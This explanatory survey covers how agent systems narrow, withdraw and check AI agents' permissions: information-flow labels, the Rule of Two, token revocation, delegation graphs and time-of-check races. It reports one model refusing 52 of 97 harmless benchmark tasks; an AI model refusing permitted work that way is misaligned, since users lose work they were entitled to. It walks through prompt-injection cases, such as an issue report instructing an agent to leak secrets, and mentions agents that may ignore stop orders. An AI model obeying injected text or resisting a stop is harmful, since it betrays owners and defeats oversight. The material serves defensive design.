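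*i*(program) ← min(*i*(program), *i*(data)).

An agent whose integrity level drops after it reads untrusted data can no longer change anything above its new level. The equivalent for secrecy is the high-water mark, which Clark Weissman introduced in 1969. Under this rule, if someone writing a secret report looks up a word in a shared dictionary, the dictionary becomes secret, and colleagues without clearance can no longer use it.

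A weakness of both rules is that levels move in only one direction. A program that runs long enough will probably read something untrustworthy, drop to the lowest level and be unable to finish its work. The spread of restrictive secrecy labels is called label creep.

Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, combine the two rules for agents. The label on an agent's context is a pair (*R*, *t*), where *R* is the set of people who may receive the data and *t* is the level of trust. When the agent reads something labelled (*R*′, *t*′), its label becomes

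(*R* ∩ *R*′, min(*t*, *t*′)).

Suppose an agent may share its context with Alice, Ben and Carla, and it reads a document that may be shared only with Ben, Carla and Dev. From then on, it may share its context only with Ben and Carla. Further reading never lifts a restriction, because an untrustworthy document stays in the context even after the agent reads a trustworthy one.

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates label creep in teams of agents, without running any language models. It counts the tool calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. There were more of these calls when messages went through a central coordinating agent than when agents contacted each other directly, and the gap widened as tasks grew from 4 to 20 calls. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents reduced the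 spread, but no arrangement prevented it.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), the source of Parkinson and colleagues' forbidden combination, is a simpler guideline. It recommends that, within one session, an agent have at most two of the three properties (untrusted input, access to sensitive systems or private data, and a way to change things or communicate externally) unless a person or another reliable check supervises it. The most damaging attacks need all three, because injected text has to reach the agent, which then has to fetch private data and send it out.

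An agent can switch from one pair to another during a session. In Meta's example, it starts with internet access, then permanently gives up external communication before it opens internal systems. The switch has to be one-way because the web pages it read are still in its context. The build agent could read both the forum and private source code if the owner approved each post.

The rule is easy to apply because nobody has to label any data. But an agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. For example, one that has read a malicious forum post and can change a public repository could insert a fault without seeing anything private, unless the designer counts that repository as a sensitive system. Meta also warns that the rule doesn't prevent an agent's own mistakes.

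### Labels that follow the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, a system from Microsoft researchers that attaches an integrity label and a confidentiality label to each piece of data. Fides combines the labels of everything in the context and checks the result before each tool call.

Microsoft has since added Fides to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts problem reports for a public code repository. An outsider reports a broken build and includes instructions for the agent to reveal the project's secrets. The agent's context starts out trusted and public.

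| Tool call | Label on the result | Context afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the report | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public | Allowed |
| Read a file of secrets | Trusted, private | Untrusted, private | Allowed |
| Post a comment on the report | None, because the call doesn't run | Untrusted, private | Blocked, because comments accept only public data |

The injected text has misled the model by the second call, but the third call is blocked regardless of what the model decides. The first call also removes the agent's permission to write files, because the file-writing tool can't run in an untrusted context. The comment tool checks only confidentiality, so before the agent opened the secrets, the injected text could have led it to post a misleading comment.

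In this trace, Fides applies the low-water-mark rule with a second label for secrecy. It can also keep untrusted data out of the context. The harness stores the data under a variable name and shows the model only the name, so the context keeps its label. The model can pass the name to a tool without reading the data. If the model needs information about the data, a separate model with no tools can read it and answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no.

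CaMeL, another design from 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that a planning model writes a complete program from the user's request before any outside data arrive. A second model, which has no access to privileged tools, processes those data. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks the values passed to each tool. A policy might block an email that contains private data if the recipient isn't allowed to read them.

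Outside text can affect which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a step that the planner didn't write. This suits tasks with predictable steps, but it works less well for the failing build, because the planner would have to write a branch for every possible cause before seeing the log.

### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues measured how much work the low-water-mark approach prevents. They ran AgentDojo's everyday tasks with GPT-4o, without attacks, and recorded the share of tasks each design completed.

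| Design | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| One label for the whole context | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Fides, with hidden variables | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

In separate runs with attacks, 152 attacks succeeded without enforcement and none under either enforced design. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, often misused the hidden variables. With o1, a stronger model, Fides's average lead over the single label grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

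The latest results for CaMeL are from October 2026. Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran CaMeL in each one. They also tested multi-CaMeL, their own version, which tracks untrusted data as it passes between agents. Each cell below gives the share of harmless tasks completed, then the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
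|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% / 0.0% | 73.2% / 0.0% | 66.0% / 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% / 1.5% | 53.6% / 0.0% | 52.6% / 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% / 36.1% | 38.1% / 0.5% | 24.7% / 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% / 24.6% | 42.3% / 0.4% | 26.8% / 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% / 2.1% | 13.4% / 0.0% | 7.2% / 0.0% |

Fable 5's low scores are partly due to its refusal of 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, possibly because they resembled a security test. Of the other 45, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version of CaMeL.

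The newest models lose less work under CaMeL but gain less protection against these attacks. They may still need CaMeL, because the test used attacks that were fixed in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large competition in which attackers who adapted their methods succeeded against every frontier model. The test also used no policies on where data could go, so it measured only the separation of planning from data. Adding such policies could block more tasks.

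Every successful attack on ordinary CaMeL crossed from one agent to another. A coordinating agent placed text from a web page inside its instructions to a messaging agent, which treated the text as a request from its user. Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and outside data through separate channels, and the receiving planner sees only the instructions.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested newer models on 20 simulated office workflows, comparing their own system, APPA, with Fides. With GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash, APPA completed 88–90% of tasks and no attacks succeeded. The Fides set-ups completed 36–46% of tasks, and 26–35% of attacks succeeded. These results are weak evidence about Fides, because the policies Kravchenko and colleagues wrote for it left out several rules that the workflows tested, such as sending a document only to one exact recipient.

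When a check fails, APPA normally suggests permitted ways to continue, such as getting an approval. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% of tasks with these suggestions and 35.0% without them, and no attack succeeded in either case. The suggestions therefore recovered most of the lost work without giving up the protection the test measured.

### Risk scores

A system can also narrow permissions when the agent's behaviour looks suspicious. *Microsoft Targets Rogue AI Agents With Dynamic Permissions, Risk Scoring* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Microsoft announced an extension of its Project Perception in October 2026. The new controls grant access for each task, score an agent's risk continuously and tighten its access as the risk rises. Microsoft advises companies to treat agents as insiders.

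A score can combine signals that are each too weak to justify a restriction. Suppose the build agent contacts an unfamiliar server, reads far more files than usual and keeps retrying a refused action. None of these actions breaks a rule, but together they may be a good reason to suspend publishing. A score might also catch an agent that the rules about reading would miss because it went wrong without reading anything untrusted.

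With a fixed rule, the owner can work out in advance what the agent will be unable to do after it opens a forum thread. A score doesn't offer the same assurance, because an attacker may keep the agent's behaviour ordinary enough to stay below the threshold, or may need only one action, which the agent takes before the score rises. A score also makes it harder to explain to the owner why the agent lost a permission.

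If the score falls again, the agent regains permissions without anyone approving it, which is also the problem with a suspension that ends after ten minutes. It is safer to use the score only to remove permissions that the fixed rules would allow.

### When narrowing goes wrong

An outsider can stop a task by causing the agent to lose permissions. If the build agent loses its permission to write files after reading an untrusted report, anyone who can file a report may be able to block the repair. A blocked repair is better than a tampered release, but it could delay an urgent fix.

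The system can reduce the problem by telling the agent, before it reads something, which permissions it would lose. In APPA, a call that would narrow the agent's permissions goes ahead only after the agent accepts the loss, so the agent can save its work first. The agent can also create a temporary branch, which is a copy of itself with its own context. The branch can read a report and return only a few fields, such as a ticket number and a severity from a fixed list. It starts with all the restrictions of the original agent, so creating a branch can't remove any. Discarding the branch removes the text it read but doesn't undo anything it did, such as sending a message.

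Labels can also be wrong. The defaults Microsoft describes treat the output of an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, so one forgotten label can remove the protection. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted is safer, but it would stop more legitimate work. APPA marks such data as unknown, tries to determine the label only when an action depends on it, and refuses the action if it can't.

Checking an agent's label only before a tool call can miss a leak that happens during the call. One of the tools that Kravchenko and colleagues tested reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single call. The label the agent has before the call would allow this, so APPA checks the label that the agent would have afterwards.

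Data can also influence a decision without appearing in the result. If a program sets a value to "urgent" or "routine" depending on an untrusted message, the value contains none of the message's text. CaMeL's interpreter can miss this kind of influence and label the value as trusted. Fides doesn't try to block it, because Costa and colleagues judged that doing so would rule out too many useful actions.

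### Who may relax a label

Relaxing a label gives the agent back actions it had lost, so it needs the same approval as any other widening of permissions. Zhou and Zhang distinguish two kinds of relaxation. Endorsement lets less trusted data influence a protected decision, and declassification allows restricted data to be released.

Whoever is responsible for the thing at risk makes the decision, either directly or by setting a rule in advance. The library's owner could endorse a forum answer after checking it, but may have no right to declassify a customer's records. In APPA, the agent can request an exception, but a fixed rule, a person or a second model must approve it, within limits that the organisation has set.

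Approving one action permits less than relaxing a label. An approval in APPA covers only the exact call and leaves the label unchanged, so the agent has to ask again next time. *Prudentia*, a planner described in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), can instead ask the user to endorse the data. The user then answers fewer questions when several later actions depend on the same document, but a mistaken endorsement affects all of them. For private data, *Prudentia* asks about each call, because whether the data should be released depends on the situation. For example, a customer's error log might be fine to send to the supplier's support team but not to post on a forum.

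Some designs relax labels automatically. For example, a Fides policy can accept a yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted text. The answer may still be false, since whoever writes a report can make a minor fault look critical. Kravchenko and colleagues therefore have the organisation decide explicitly which answers count as trusted.

A system can check outgoing content for private data before releasing it. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a checker that receives the outgoing message along with every private record that may have influenced it, which helps it recognise a paraphrase that a filter looking only at the message would miss. The checker is also a model, so it can make mistakes.

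The rule that outside text can't widen a grant also applies to declassification. One of Costa and colleagues' policies allows consequential actions, such as sending data out, only when no untrusted data influenced the choice of action. If a forum post leads the build agent to ask for permission to share the full log, the system should either refuse or ask the owner, and tell the owner that the idea came from the post.

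## Withdrawing permission from a running task

Automatic rules narrow an agent's permissions only for reasons that someone foresaw. In the example of the failing build, the owner approves the release of version 2.4.1, then hears of a second fault and wants to stop it. The effect of withdrawing permission depends on how far the release has gone. The agent may not have started the upload, or other projects may already have downloaded the files.

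### What a withdrawal can still stop

| State of the release | Effect of withdrawing permission | What else the owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent hasn't asked to publish | The enforcement point refuses the request when it comes | Nothing more is necessary |
| The request is waiting in a queue | Stops the release if the queue checks the permission again before sending | Delete the request from the queue |
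| The harness has sent the request but has no answer | Blocks another attempt, but not this one | Ask the registry to cancel the request or report what happened to it |
| The registry has published the release | Prevents further releases | Remove the version or publish a corrected one |
| Other projects have downloaded it | None on those copies | Warn the projects |

Whether the agent has already submitted its request matters most, as Zhou and Zhang explain. The registry normally checks the agent's credential when the request arrives and then does the rest of the work itself, so cancelling the credential after that check doesn't stop the upload. Only the registry could stop it, and it may have no way to do so.

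If the connection times out, the owner can't tell whether the registry published the release. Withdrawing the permission prevents a retry but doesn't show whether the first request succeeded. Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping a record of the request, its unknown outcome and the grant it relied on until the service reports what happened. Some services can cancel a submitted request, recognise a duplicate or report a request's status, but many offer only some of these functions. A designer should find out which ones each service offers before letting an agent use it, because a permission system can't cancel a submitted request if the service doesn't support cancellation.

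Withdrawing access to a file blocks only future reads, so any limits on where the agent can send data it has already read must stay in place.

A harness can delay actions so that the owner can still stop them. Shah and Kathrotia cite research in which holding external actions in a buffer for validation reduced irreversible mistakes. Holding a release for ten minutes does little harm and gives the owner time to reconsider, but the same delay on every file edit would make the agent too slow to be useful.

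### Getting the news to the enforcement point

Even a request the agent makes after the withdrawal will succeed if the component that checks it hasn't received the update. Redell (1974), in *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*, studied this problem for capabilities, the references that carry permission to use a resource. Anyone who holds a capability can copy it and pass it on. This makes sharing easy, but trust can change, as when an employee leaves a company or a renter falls behind on payments, and by then the owner may not know who has copies.

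One remedy is indirection, in which the owner hands out a capability for a link that points to the resource. Every use has to go through the link, so when the owner removes it, all copies of the capability stop working at once. The owner needs a separate link for each party they might want to cut off individually.

Agent systems can get the same result with a gateway. In *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), the agent holds only a session token. At each call, a checker looks up the permissions stored for that token and attaches the user's real credentials only if those permissions cover the call. According to Zhou and Zhang, MiniScope invalidates session tokens that depend on a grant the user has revoked. This matters because each session starts with its own copy of the user's stored permissions. In any system that copies permissions this way, a withdrawal has to reach the running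 session's copy as well as the original.

A service that checks tokens without contacting the issuer will accept a token until it expires, even after permission is withdrawn. The issuer can shorten this delay by issuing short-lived tokens and refusing to renew them after a withdrawal. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a broker that creates a credential only when the agent is about to act, and refuses if someone has revoked the approval by then. However, the shortest credential the broker can issue for Amazon's cloud lasts 900 seconds, so it also restricts each credential to the approved operation and resource.

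OAuth lets an app have the issuer invalidate a token (revocation) and lets a service check with the issuer whether a token is still active (introspection). Apps often hold an access token for making calls and a longer-lived refresh token for getting new access tokens. Revoking the refresh token stops renewals, but an access token already issued may keep working at any service that doesn't check with the issuer. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for agents' access to tools, starts from OAuth and requires revocation to take effect immediately, both when the agent calls a tool and when it requests the list of available tools.

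The issuer can also notify other services when permissions change. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, an OpenID Foundation standard, defines notices that one service can send another about events such as a revoked session or a change to a user's credentials. The recipient can then end the session without waiting for the token to expire. Notices can arrive late or get lost, so tokens still need an expiry time.

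### The cost of delay and the cost of checking

Suppose an agent makes *v* calls per second with a token that lasts *T* seconds, and the news of a withdrawal takes δ seconds to arrive. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, suggest planning for up to

*v*(*T* + δ)

calls after the withdrawal. The delay adds to the token's lifetime because the issuer might renew the token just before it hears the news. For an agent that makes one call every five seconds, *v* = 0.2. If the news arrives instantly, the figures are as follows.

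| Arrangement | Calls after withdrawal, at worst | Requests to the issuer per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Token lasts an hour | 720 | 1 |
| Token lasts 15 minutes | 180 | 4 |
| Token lasts a minute | 12 | 60 |
| The service asks at every call | 0, apart from a call already under way | 720 |

If news of the withdrawal takes ten seconds to arrive, the 12 calls become 14. On average, the owner will withdraw the permission about halfway through a token's life, which halves the figures for the three token lifetimes. A short lifetime doesn't replace a quota, because at ten calls a second even the one-minute token would allow 600 calls.

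Checking every call takes very little time. Muruaga measured 0.24 milliseconds or less for 99% of authorization checks on an idle machine. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 0.92 milliseconds for a system that also records each use of an approval. For an agent that makes a call every five seconds, that adds less than 0.02% to the running time, and even a 50-millisecond check over the internet would add only 1%. MiniScope added 1–6%, including the time to work out which permissions a plan needs.

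A bigger drawback is that the service depends on the issuer. If the service can't reach the issuer, it must either refuse every call or accept tokens that the owner may have withdrawn. A reasonable compromise is to check with the issuer before any call that could have a lasting effect and rely on one-minute tokens for the rest. In the build case, an outage would then delay the release, but the agent could keep reading source code until its current token expired.

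### Actions that take a long time

A single call, such as a large download or a remote terminal session, may last an hour, so checking permission only at the start isn't enough. In the early 2000s, Jaehong Park and Ravi Sandhu proposed a model called usage control, in which the system checks permission before use begins, keeps checking during use, and ends the use if permission no longer holds.

The decision to allow access can depend on facts about the user and the resource, on things the user must do, and on outside conditions such as the time of day. Using the resource can change those facts. For example, each minute of use may reduce a prepaid balance, and the system ends the session when the balance reaches zero. An ordinary permission check at the start would test only the opening balance.

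The build agent might have permission to run tests on a shared server as long as nobody has an urgent job waiting. Under usage control, the system would stop the running tests if an urgent job arrived. This requires an enforcement point that can not only refuse an action but also interrupt one, by stopping a process or closing a connection.

In many systems, withdrawing a permission doesn't stop what was started under it. For example, deleting someone's key for SSH, a common way of logging in to a remote machine, prevents new logins, but a session they have already opened normally continues. *AuthorityLens* (2026) includes a task in which the agent has to revoke a key and end its open session without disrupting access through another key. In a similar task, the agent has to revoke a refresh token and confirm that it no longer yields new access tokens, while a separate grant keeps working.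 Testing the surviving key or grant matters because shutting down the whole service would also end the unwanted access.

### Sub-agents that share a limit

In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user lets an agent buy one item, and the agent gives two sub-agents permission to buy one item each. Together, the sub-agents can buy two items without either exceeding its own limit. Checking each sub-agent's credential would not reveal the problem, because both credentials are valid.

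The sub-agents need to share one limit. Before buying an item, a sub-agent asks the service that keeps the limit to reserve one. The service checks and reduces the remaining number in an atomic operation, a single step that nothing can interrupt. If these were separate steps, both sub-agents could read that one item remained before either had reserved it.

Muruaga's system applies the same idea to budgets. Before each action, it updates the amount used, and it counts the parent's earlier spending toward the sub-agent's budget. Xu and colleagues make the parent give up or reserve part of its own allowance when it delegates, so that parent and sub-agent can't both use the same approval.

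If a sub-agent's order times out, the service can't determine whether the purchase went through. Releasing the reservation could lead to a second purchase, while keeping it could block the task unnecessarily. For purchases and other actions that are hard to undo, the service should usually keep the reservation until the shop reports the outcome. When the user withdraws the permission, the service must also cancel any unused reservations, which could otherwise remain valid after the permission ends.

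### Withdrawing one delegation among several

In larger systems, an agent may get the same permission from more than one other agent. Suppose the library's owner lets a build agent and a release agent read the repository. Both pass this permission to the same testing agent, which passes it to a log-analysis agent run by another company. The build agent then withdraws the permission it gave the testing agent.

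Cutting off the testing agent and everything below it would be a mistake, because the release agent still wants both agents to work. Liu and colleagues represent the delegations as arrows in a graph *G*. Let reach(*G*) be the set of agents that one can get to from the owner by following arrows. Withdrawing the delegation *e* should remove permission from

reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*}),

which is the set of agents whose every route from the owner passed through *e*. In the example this set is empty. Without the release agent, it would contain both the testing agent and the log-analysis agent. A system that followed delegations only within the owner's organisation would then miss the log-analysis agent.

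Liu and colleagues compared these approaches on recorded runs of LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows. In all 320 cases where a shared agent had another source of permission, their rule left it working, while cutting off the whole branch stopped it. Following delegations only within one organisation missed agents in all 880 cases where the withdrawal should have reached another organisation. Liu and colleagues designed the workflows themselves, so the results show what each rule does but not how often the problem occurs in practice.

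The effects of simultaneous withdrawals must be calculated together. If the build agent and the release agent both withdraw, the testing agent loses its permission. Calculating each withdrawal separately misses this, because each calculation assumes the other delegation remains. In randomly generated graphs, adding up the results of separate calculations missed at least one agent that had lost permission in about 21% of cases. The joint calculation takes about 2 milliseconds for 2,000 agents. Checking the signatures that prove the result takes nearly half a second, but this happens only when a withdrawal arrives, not at every call.

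The rule works only if any one source of permission is enough, so it would need changing for a resource that requires two approvals. It also leaves open a version of the confused deputy problem, in which the testing agent keeps working on the build agent's request using the permission it got from the release agent. To prevent this, the system should record which delegation each job relies on and stop any job whose delegation is withdrawn, even if the agent stays authorized.

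### How one approval can pay for several actions

Limiting an approval to one use doesn't necessarily limit the agent to one action. Xu and colleagues give the example of a user who approves a $500 transfer. The issuer creates a single-use token, the agent uses it, and the bank makes the transfer. The bank's confirmation then gets lost, so the agent requests the transfer again. The issuer has a record that the old token was used, but not that the approval was, so it issues a new token and the bank sends another $500.

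Agents often propose an action again when the outcome of their first attempt is uncertain. Xu and colleagues gave models from three families 282 high-risk actions, such as payments and credential changes, and made each outcome uncertain in one of four ways. The models proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8% of 10,152 runs.

| Reason the outcome was uncertain | Runs in which the model proposed the action again |
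|---|---|
| Lost confirmation | 58.0% |
| Timeout | 46.0% |
| Ambiguous answer | 31.0% |
| Delegation or restart | 24.0% |

These figures come from situations designed to cause confusion, so ordinary tasks would produce fewer repeats. But the models weren't under attack. Trying again after a timeout is often sensible, and the problem is a system that treats the second request as a new approval.

Their solution, CapLease, keeps a permanent record of each approval, what it covers and how many uses remain. A request for the same action under the same approval leads back to the same record, whichever token the agent presents. Each use of the approval moves through the states

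issued → prepared → committed.

The record changes to "prepared" just before the system contacts the outside service, and to "committed" when the service confirms the action. The system creates an identifier at the "prepared" stage that stays the same across retries. If the agent crashes and resumes, it sends the request with that identifier, so the service can return the earlier result without repeating the action.

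The record also determines whether a withdrawal came in time. If the owner withdraws the approval while it is "issued", the action can't begin. Once it is "prepared", the withdrawal is too late, because the service may already have acted. Xu and colleagues ran 28,200 races between a withdrawal and an action, split between CapLease and a version that kept all the information on a server, and found no violations in either. The permanent record is therefore essential, and the token's format matters much less.

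CapLease still depends on the outside service to act on the identifier. If the service ignores it, a retry can repeat the action, as happened in one of Xu and colleagues' control tests. CapLease also has to recognise when two differently written requests mean the same thing. It missed 0.9% of equivalent requests with rules written for each tool, and 13.9% without them. Zhou and Zhang point out harder cases, in which an agent splits one purchase into two smaller ones or switches to a different tool.

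Restoring an earlier state can also make a used approval look unused. This happens when the harness returns the whole system to a snapshot from before the transfer and the approval record is part of that snapshot. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping approvals, with a count of how often the agent has used each one, in a separate store that the agent can't change. The harness should leave that store alone when it restores everything else.

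### Stopping halfway

Withdrawing permission can be correct and still leave the user worse off. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) describes an agent trying to rent a flat. It has permission to send certain documents and to pay a holding deposit, which the user forfeits if the application fails. After it pays, the letting agency's own agent demands the user's full bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor detects the violation and ends the task, which protects the user's data but costs them the deposit. Someone handling the application in person could have objected, negotiated, or handed over the documents.

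An established remedy is to pair each step with a compensating action that undoes it or limits the harm if a later step fails. Bhatia and Neuman propose attaching the compensating action to the credential itself, because an outside agent that receives the credential may never see the rest of the plan. They haven't tested this. They also suspect that developers might check less carefully beforehand if recovery is easy, though nobody has measured this in agent systems.

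Compensation, which means undoing the effects of completed steps, needs its own permissions. Suppose the build agent has uploaded the Windows version of a release but not the macOS and Linux versions when the owner withdraws permission to publish. Removing the Windows version requires permission to delete from the registry, which the agent shouldn't normally have. A service outside the agent can hold that permission and use it only for files from the interrupted release.

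Some losses, including the forfeited deposit, have no compensating action. Bhatia and Neuman argue that in such cases the system should ask the user before it abandons the task, with a short summary of what it has completed, what it has undone, what is still pending and what it can't reverse. The monitor could block the sending of the bank history and keep the application open while the user decides. Blocking one action is often enough and does much less harm than ending the whole task.

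When the owner wants to end the task, the system can stop it at once or let it reach a safe point, such as the end of a database update. Let *p* be the chance that the agent would misuse its permission before the safe point, *D* the damage it would do, and *H* the harm of leaving the work unfinished. Stopping at once is better when

*pD* > *H*.

The owner will rarely know these numbers, but the reason for the withdrawal is a good guide to them. If the agent has started contacting an unfamiliar server, *p* is high and the system should stop it immediately. If the owner has only changed their mind about a new feature, *p* is low, and halting a database update partway could leave customers unable to log in. Publishing a faulty release is different because finishing the job causes the damage, even if the agent behaves perfectly.

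An agent allowed to continue to a safe point shouldn't keep all its permissions. The system can cut them to the ones the current step needs and set a deadline. The designer should define the safe points in advance, since an agent that chose its own could keep putting them off. The enforcement point has to apply the deadline, because the agent may not follow an instruction to stop.

If the system undoes the interrupted work, it may also have to clear the model's cached computation. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which cached computation left over from abandoned work changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the text of that work was no longer in the prompt. Rebuilding the cache fixed all 25.

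Bhatia and Neuman note that the user may be asleep or offline when a task has to stop. The owner can prepare for this when approving the action, for example by specifying that if anyone withdraws approval for version 2.4.1 during the upload, the service removes the files already uploaded and leaves the previous version in place.

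## How a permission check goes out of date before the action

A permission check goes out of date when the owner withdraws the permission, but it can also go out of date while the permission stays the same. Suppose the owner approves releasing the files in a folder, and another program replaces one of those files before the build agent uploads them. The agent still has permission to upload the folder, but the owner never approved the new file. Both cases are time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaws. Operating system researchers described these in the 1970s, and the standard fixes also apply to agents.

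### A file name that comes to point elsewhere

Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, explain the best-known example. On Unix, some programs run with the administrator's powers no matter who starts them. Suppose one of these programs saves a log to a file that the user names. It should write there only if the user could have done so without its help, so it makes two calls to the operating system:

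1. A call to `access` checks whether the user may write to the file with that name.
2. A call to `open` opens the file with that name for writing.

The program has the administrator's powers, so the second call would succeed for any file, and the first call is the only protection. If someone switches the name between the two calls to point to the system's password file, the program checks a harmless file and then opens the password file. Several versions of xterm, a common terminal program, had this flaw.

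Bishop and Dilger show that an attacker needs two things. There must be a gap between two operations, the second of which relies on the first, and someone untrusted must be able to change what the name refers to during that gap. Let *w*(*I*, *x*) be true if an untrusted user can do this to *x* during the interval *I*. For a file *f* inside folders *d*<sub>1</sub> to *d*<sub>*n*</sub>,

*w*(*I*, *d*<sub>1</sub>/…/*d*<sub>*n*</sub>/*f*) = *w*(*I*, *d*<sub>1</sub>) ∨ … ∨ *w*(*I*, *d*<sub>*n*</sub>) ∨ *w*(*I*, *f*),

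where ∨ means "or". One badly protected folder anywhere along the path is therefore enough. Bishop and Dilger built a tool that searches source code for such gaps, and their analysis turned up a flaw nobody had known about. They left it to a person to work out who could exploit each gap, because that depends on how each computer is set up.

One fix is to keep a reference to the object instead of its name. When a Unix program opens a file, it receives a file descriptor, which refers to the file itself. Changing what the name points to afterwards doesn't affect the descriptor, so the program can open the file first and then check the open file.

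The other fix is to make the check part of the action. FreeBSD's *Race Conditions*, a page of advice for programmers, recommends that a privileged program switch to the user's permissions and call `open` directly. The operating system then checks the user's permission as part of opening the file, so no earlier result can go out of date.

A file descriptor fixes which file the program uses, but not what the file contains. To keep the release's contents fixed too, the system could copy the approved files to a place where no other program can write, then upload the copy. It could also record a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the files' contents, and refuse to upload anything that doesn't match it.

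### A page that changes under a click

People using websites face a similar problem. In clickjacking, a malicious page tricks a visitor into clicking something they didn't mean to. In one version, the page shows a harmless button, then replaces it with a sensitive one just before the click. In *Clickjacking*, Huang, Moshchuk and colleagues describe this as a loss of temporal integrity, the guarantee that the user intended a click at the moment it happened.

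People typically need a few hundred milliseconds to react to a visual change, so a page can swap buttons before a user can respond. Some browser makers responded by making security dialogs ignore clicks for a short time after they appear, but the delay reportedly annoyed many users. Huang and colleagues designed an alternative that lets a site mark its sensitive buttons. When the user clicks one, the browser checks that the user had a clear view of it and enough time to take it in. The check added at most 30 milliseconds.

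Agents leave a much longer gap. An agent that works through a screen takes a screenshot, sends it to the model, waits for an answer and then clicks. In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) timed this on ten ordinary desktop tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 and found an average of 6.51 seconds between the screenshot and the click, ranging from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. A person who is about to click keeps looking at the screen, but the model has only that screenshot until the agent takes another. If the action also needs the owner's approval, the gap lasts until the owner answers, which could be the next morning.

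### Counting exposed sequences

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, August 2025) was the first study of these flaws in agents. Its benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, consists of the 66 everyday tasks from AgentDojo that need at least two tool calls. Lilienthal and Hong went through the correct sequence of calls for each task by hand. They labelled a task as exposed if an early call reads something, such as an email or a calendar, and a later call depends on it not having changed. Fifty-six of the 66 tasks were exposed.

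They then tested three defences, with GPT-4o as the agent's model.

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Rewrite the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later | Exposed plans fell from 55 to 53 |
| Watch for pairs of tool calls that a model has marked as risky | Detected 25% of the exposed sequences |
| Fuse a risky pair of calls into one tool | The average gap fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds |
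| All three together | Exposed runs fell from 12% to 8% |

Rewriting the request had little effect, probably because most requests were explicit enough to leave the agent few other ways to do the task. Detection was weak because the model had marked the risky pairs from the tools' descriptions alone, without any information about what the user wanted. The 25% was measured on the benchmark's own correct sequences, and the rate fell to 14% on the plans the agent produced.

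Fusing tools worked best, and it resembles the Unix fix of merging the check with the use. But it saves time by removing the model's chance to think between the two calls. That is fine when the agent looks up a channel and posts a message it has already written, but not when it reads an invoice and pays it, because the model needs to consider the invoice first. Something could also still change during the remaining 0.07 seconds unless the service prevents other changes while the fused tool runs.

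All these figures count exposed sequences, not successful attacks. Lilienthal and Hong didn't change anything while the agents were working, so their labels mostly cover the first of Bishop and Dilger's two conditions, that a gap exists. Many of the gaps are probably harmless. For example, if an agent finds a free hour in a calendar and someone else books it a second later, the result is a double booking. The improvement from 12% to 8% is only about three runs out of 66. It isn't clear why only 12% of runs counted as exposed when hand-labelling had found 55 exposed plans, so the two results are hard to compare.

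### Web pages that change while the model thinks

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, went further and changed things while agents were working. They define the flaw by what an action affects. Let *s*<sub>c</sub> be the state of the page when the agent looks at it, *s*<sub>u</sub> the state when the agent acts, and Bind(*a*, *s*) the element or value to which action *a* applies in state *s*. The flaw occurs when

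*s*<sub>c</sub> ≠ *s*<sub>u</sub> and Bind(*a*, *s*<sub>c</sub>) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s*<sub>u</sub>).

The second condition matters because pages change all the time. A new headline at the top of the page does no harm if the agent's click still lands on the right button.

Researchers ran ten popular open-source agents on all nine test pages of their DynWeb benchmark, which change on a fixed schedule, and on five added cases from real sites, including the rotating promotions on Amazon's and eBay's home pages.

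| What changes | Example | Cases | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | A subscription pop-up covers the link the agent is about to click | 5 | 7 of 10 |
| Data | A ticket goes from $500 to $700 when the user's limit is $600 | 7 | 10 of 10 |
| Validity | A one-time password expires before the agent submits it | 2 | 10 of 10 |

An agent that failed one case of a given type failed every case of that type. These results show that none of the ten agents reliably checked again before acting. They don't show how often this causes trouble in practice, because the test pages were designed to change at a bad moment. Some failures are also mild. In two of the real-site cases, the agent fails if it reports a share price or a Bitcoin price that has since moved, and when a password expires, the agent usually only has to try again.

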